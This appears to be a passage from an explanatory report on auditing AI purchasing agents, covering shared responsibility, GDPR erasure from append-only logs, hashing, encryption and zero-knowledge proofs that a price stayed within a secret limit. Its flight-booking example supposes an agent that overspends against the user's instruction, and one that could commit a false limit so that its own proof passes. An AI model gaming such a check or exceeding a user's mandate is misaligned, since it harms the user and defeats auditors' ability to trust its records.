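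The committee delivered its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (2026). Neely's *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026) summarises Recommendation 22 as saying that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when agents carry out tasks for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. That principle rules out Air Canada's argument but does not determine which of three companies should refund a ticket.

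Neely concludes that businesses should build their records before the first complaint. The same commentary describes a submission to the committee in which the company ValiDATA AI lists five things an agent needs before it acts: identity, authority, constraints, evidence and recourse. The list sensibly separates recourse from evidence, since a company could provide excellent evidence but give people no way to use it.

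**Many hands.** A complete record may also name so many contributors that nobody seems responsible. Besides the three companies in the flight case, there are the developers of the underlying models, the engineers who wrote the agents' instructions and the managers who approved them. Each can truthfully point to someone else in the log. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond:

- Hold the organisation responsible as a whole, without finding the individual.
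- Hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below.
- Hold any member responsible for what the group did.
- Hold each person responsible for their own contribution.

The first approach works well within one company. Moffatt, for example, won without identifying who had set up the chatbot. But it doesn't divide responsibility between companies, and no manager has authority over all three. Making any one company pay the full refund would be convenient for the traveller but could be unfair to the airline, which only sold the seat the agency asked for. Bovens considers it fairest to judge people by their individual contributions, which is also the approach that needs the most detailed records.

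A record may lead people to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. In Elish's analogy, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

An audit trail could easily produce this effect. Suppose the agent had shown the traveller a "Confirm booking" button, with the price in small print and 20 seconds to respond. The log would record "approved by user, 10:02:47", and this might be the only entry that names a human. An investigator could treat that approval as settling who was accountable. The same could happen to an agency employee who nominally supervised 500 bookings an hour.

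A record would reduce this risk if it included what the approver saw, how long they had, and whether they could have refused or changed the purchase. These details would also show when the approver was at fault, for instance if the screen displayed $1,150 in large type and did not proceed until they entered the amount.

### Does accountability require auditability?

These criticisms show that records are not sufficient for accountability. Nian and colleagues claim only that auditability is necessary, so the criticisms do not refute that claim. But Nian and colleagues use "accountability" to mean reaching a verdict from the record alone, and the need for adequate records follows from that meaning.

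Strict liability, under which someone can be liable for harm without being at fault, is a harder test for the claim. Laws on defective products commonly work this way for injuries and damaged property, though usually not for a purely financial loss such as an overpriced ticket. If a law required the supplier of a purchasing agent to refund any purchase above the customer's limit, the traveller would have to prove the limit, the price and who supplied the agent. It would not matter whether the agent had misread the fare, trusted the agency or ignored the instruction.

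Contract law already contains a milder version of this idea. According to UNCITRAL, Article 8 starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the system's output. This rule determines who must honour a contract rather than who must pay compensation, but it too assigns responsibility regardless of why the system acted as it did.

The traveller could therefore get a refund without semantic auditability. If accountability means only that somebody pays, Nian and colleagues' claim is too strong. But even under strict liability, the supplier would need evidence of the limit and of any later changes, or customers could invent a low limit whenever they regretted a purchase. If it wanted to recover the refund from the agency, it would also need proof that the agency had dropped the limit. That dispute would at least be between two businesses, which can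 usually afford an investigation better than the traveller can.

Strict liability also compensates only people who know they have suffered a loss. A traveller who paid $390, unaware that the airline would have taken $350, has no reason to complain. And strict liability can let a company pay without explaining itself. The agency could keep its standing instruction and treat occasional refunds as a business expense, so it would face a consequence without much accountability in Bovens's sense. Suppliers might respond to the extra risk by charging more or refusing open-ended tasks.

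When a traveller sets a clear limit on a purchase, strict liability and a short record of the mandate and price would probably serve them better than a full reconstruction they had no power to act on. This approach would do little for a traveller who asked their agent to "get a good deal", because no fixed limit would trigger the refund. That traveller would still need the fuller record and a forum willing to judge whether the agent's choices were good enough.

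## What does recording everything expose, and what can be left out?

The record that would help the traveller who asked for a good deal would also contain things that all three parties have reason to keep secret. Suppose one shared log held every message, offer, rule and identifier from the flight purchase:

| Part of the record | What a reader learns | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The traveller will pay up to $400 | The airline, in the next negotiation |
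| Agency's rules and commission | What the agency earns from a business-class sale | The airline and rival agencies |
| Refused offers and internal limits | The lowest fare the airline would accept | Customers and rival airlines |
| Booking details | The traveller's name, passport number and dates away from home | Fraudsters and burglars |
| Delegation chain | Which agency and airline work together | Competitors of both |

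The first row matters most in bargaining. Suppose the airline would accept as little as $350 for a seat and the traveller would pay up to $400, which leaves $50 to divide. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near $375. An airline that has read the mandate from the traveller's last purchase can hold out for $399. In Liu's benchmark, a customer's agent that revealed a $145 threshold got exactly $145.

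Equal access to the records would still favour the airline, because it negotiates thousands of times a day and could learn from every record, while the traveller buys a few tickets a year.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a full audit trail may contain health, legal or financial details about people who took no part in the transaction. Showing the trail even to an auditor could violate the rules the audit is meant to check.

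### What a log of hashes still reveals

The companies could publish only a hash of each record and keep the contents private. But Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering even a hash reveals when an interaction took place. If a firm's agent normally registers two travel records a week and then registers 60 in one night, a competitor watching the log could guess that something important is under way.

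The identifiers that join records also reveal a lot. A shared trace identifier shows roughly how large a task is, and the delegation chain names everyone who handled the task earlier. From that chain, the airline could learn which company supplies the traveller's agent and try to bypass the agency next time.

A plain hash may not hide the content. If the airline knows everything in a record except the price limit, it can hash a version of the record with each whole-dollar limit from $1 to $10,000 and look for a match. An ordinary laptop could do this in well under a second.

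### Deleting from a log that nobody can edit

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, to keep it no longer than necessary, and in many cases to erase it on request. An append-only log is designed to make erasure difficult. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs for a legal claim, so the airline could probably keep the purchase record while a refund dispute is open. The mere possibility of a future dispute would not justify keeping it forever.

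Logging is a form of data processing under the GDPR. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed append-only records in July 2026 in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The guidelines cover blockchains, which are shared append-only databases copied across many computers, but much of the reasoning also applies to transparency logs. The EDPB rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for keeping data. If nobody planned for deletion, a company may have to delete the whole chain. The EDPB advises companies to store personal data elsewhere and put only a proof of its existence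 on the chain.

When a company erases the data stored outside the log, the remaining log entry still helps to verify neighbouring entries, but in the EDPB's words it has "lost all its semantics". Effective erasure removes the explanation even if the log remains intact, so a company has to decide in advance how long it will be able to explain a deal.

It is less clear whether the leftover hash is personal data. The EDPB treats it as personal data, but the EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the status of pseudonymised data can depend on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*). By that reasoning, a hash might be personal data for the airline, which can match it to a booking, but not for a log operator that cannot. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*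 criticises the guidelines for not explaining when hashing makes data anonymous after this ruling.

New legislation may help. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the final text.

### Does dissolving an agreement mean deleting it?

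The Liquid Interfaces design seems to contain a similar conflict. Correa de Sá and colleagues require agents to dissolve every interaction, and treat any negotiated format, agreement or permission that persists as a violation of the protocol. But they promise that an investigator can later reconstruct the terms and policies, which the design cannot allow if dissolving means deleting.

Dissolving an agreement is better understood as ending its force without destroying the evidence of it. An expired lease no longer lets the tenant live in the flat, but it still proves what the rent was. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retain information between tasks, similarly distinguishes stored items that serve as evidence from those that act as executable commitments.

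Other parts of the Liquid Interfaces paper support this reading. Its rule against lasting ties between agents "does not forbid learning" and only bars agents from treating old arrangements as binding. The design also ranks agents partly by how their past interactions turned out, which requires keeping some history. In the flight case, the system could revoke the agent's permission to pay but keep a read-only copy of the airline's offer. The copy should include any meanings the agents negotiated, or an auditor may not know what "flexible" meant in that session.

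The distinction resolves most, but not all, of the conflict. Suppose the airline promises a refund if the traveller cancels by 3 May, and the agents dissolve the interaction in March, after the airline issues the ticket. The promise has to remain binding as well as readable, but the protocol as written invalidates it. The agents would have to move such promises into a separate contract before dissolving the interaction. The GDPR also applies to historical records, so calling the copy "evidence" does not determine how long the airline may keep it.

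Old records can also have unintended effects. An agent that finds last month's $380 offer may treat it as current, and Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to lapse. It would be safer to prevent negotiating agents from accessing the archive.

### What each remedy costs the auditor

Each of the main ways to limit exposure also makes some audit questions unanswerable:

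| Remedy | What it hides | What becomes unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Content stored apart from its logged hash | The content, from readers of the log | What the terms were, if the owner loses or withholds the content |
| Salted hashes | Values that outsiders could guess | Whether a supplied copy is genuine, once the salt is gone |
| Encryption to a named auditor | The content, from everyone else | For the traveller's own expert, whether the auditor read the record correctly |
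| Destroyed keys | The content, from everyone | What the parties agreed and why |
| A separate identifier for each service | Links between companies | Which airline offer answered which request, unless someone supplies the mapping |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The values behind a yes-or-no answer | How close the price came to the limit, or whether the deal was good |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts a small record with a hash in the log and stores the full content elsewhere. If the company loses the content, the log proves only that a record existed. *Mandato* (2026) hides only the sensitive values in each logged call. A salt, a long random value hashed together with the data, prevents the guessing attack on the $400 limit. But if the user's agent and the agency use different salts, an auditor cannot tell from the hashes alone whether both recorded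 the same limit.

**Encryption and key destruction.** In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the company derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then derives a key for each event from the batch key. It can give an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand just three keys. Erasing a single event is harder because the company can regenerate the event's key from the batch key, and the batch key from the master secret. It would have to destroy the batch key and destroy or replace the master secret. Destroying the batch key would also make the other events in the batch unreadable unless the company re-encrypted them first. Using a separate random key for each purchase would simplify erasure but leave the company with more keys to protect.

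Key destruction works even on backups that the company cannot rewrite, and it can leave the log usable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears the encrypted content of old entries, records that it has done so, and can still verify the hash chain. After such a deletion, an auditor of the flight purchase could prove that the system had allowed a payment, but not which ticket it was for.

Destroying a key does not erase what an agent has already learned from the data. If the agency's agent has noted that this customer pays up to $400, the note survives. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) examines a strict rule that also deletes every memory whose author could see the erased message. A memory based on f messages then survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f, where p is the share of messages that users erase. If users erase 1% of messages, a note based on four messages survives 96% of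 the time, but a summary based on 200 survives 13%. The paper therefore recommends writing memories from short extracts.

**Separate identifiers.** Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or replacing the delegation chain with an opaque code when a request leaves a company. Services then cannot link the traveller's activity just by comparing identifiers. But if the agency loses or withholds its record of what the identifiers or codes stand for, the auditor has to guess whether query 9934 or 9935 belonged to the traveller.

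### Proving that a price was within a secret limit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses such proofs to show that a secret order of $7.35 million is below a public cap of $10 million. The flight case is the reverse, because the auditor knows the price and the limit is secret.

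The proof begins with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a limit L, the user's software picks a secret random number r and computes

C = L·G + r·H

G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, a structure in which points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. C reveals nothing about L because of the random r, and in practice nobody can find a different limit that produces the same C. For a refundable fare of $380 and a limit of $400, in cents:

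1. Before the negotiation, the user's software computes C with L = 40,000, and the user signs C as part of the mandate.
2. The agent buys the ticket. The auditor gets the price, p = 38,000, from the airline's record and computes D = C − p·G, which equals (L − p)·G + r·H. D is therefore a commitment to the difference, 2,000, although the auditor cannot see that number.
3. The agent supplies a range proof that the number hidden in D is between 0 and 2³² − 1. A simple way to do this is to commit to 32 binary digits and prove that each is 0 or 1 without saying which.
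4. The auditor checks the proof. If it passes, L − p is not negative, so the price was within the limit.

For the $1,150 ticket, the difference would be −75,000. Arithmetic on the curve wraps around like a clock, so −75,000 becomes a number more than 70 digits long. That is far outside the range, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof.

This takes little computing time or storage. In Gopalakrishna's tests on one virtual processor, an efficient method called Bulletproofs took 6.2 milliseconds to produce a 32-bit range proof and 1.0 millisecond to check it. The proof took up 608 bytes. The simple digit-by-digit method needed about 28 kilobytes and three-quarters of a second.

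However, the proof covers only the number in the commitment, which may not be the user's real limit. If the agent made the commitment, it could enter $5,000 and pass. The user therefore has to sign C beforehand, and a new limit needs a new commitment linked to the latest version of the mandate.

Repeated proofs can also reveal the limit. If the airline could request a proof for any price, it could find a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,000 with ten yes-or-no answers. The agent should therefore issue a proof only for a completed purchase, and only to the auditor.

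Questions such as "Was this a good deal?" are much harder to handle this way because they do not reduce to arithmetic. Gopalakrishna cites a result in which proving that a 13-billion-parameter language model ran correctly takes about 15 minutes, and such a proof would not explain the model's choice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats proofs about whole delegation chains as an open research problem. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, consider full zero-knowledge auditing best suited to audits on demand, so it would fit an occasional dispute better than every fare search.

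### Recording more when more is at stake

Storage costs are seldom a good reason to record less. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, mostly on synthetic data, an event took 272 bytes in a plain log and 512 bytes with a structured format and tamper protection. A million protected events would need about half a gigabyte, though long messages would add to this. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds. The researchers estimate that publishing a combined hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

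Keeping a busy log complete and searchable may be more difficult. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an audit ledger silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. When the ledger held 50,000 lines, its two types of query took 164 and 676 milliseconds. Recording every trivial step could therefore make the important records harder to find and, in a badly built system, could cause some of them to be lost.

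A sensible compromise would be to grade records by how much harm an action could do and how hard it is to reverse. The retention periods below would have to meet any legal minimum.

| Stakes | Flight case | What to record | How long to keep the content readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A fare search | Identifiers, time, search terms and the names of any personal fields sent | A few weeks |
| Medium | A refundable $380 ticket | Also the mandate version, accepted offer, policy results and outcome | Until the refund period ends |
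| High | A non-cancellable $1,150 ticket | Also all messages, refused offers and approvals, encrypted to an auditor | Until the deadline for legal claims |

Even a high-stakes record can leave things out. An auditor checking the rule against sending passport data to the agency needs to know whether the message had a passport field, but not the passport number. Whether to record an agent's written reasoning is harder to decide. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because logging it may raise privacy or intellectual property problems and may breach providers' contracts. Without it, though, an auditor can't find a sentence in which the agent misread the fare.

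The main weakness of grading is that nobody knows the stakes at the start. The message that omits the $400 limit looks like part of an ordinary fare search until the agent buys the wrong ticket. Companies could therefore keep everything encrypted for a few weeks, then delete it automatically unless the task ends in a high-stakes action or someone complains. The triggers for keeping records, such as a price above the limit or a non-refundable fare, should be fixed in advance so that a company cannot reclassify an embarrassing purchase as low-stakes afterwards.

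Such triggers would preserve the messages behind the $1,150 ticket, but they would miss a refundable $390 ticket bought even though the airline would have accepted $350. If the traveller became suspicious three months later, the refused offers would already be gone.
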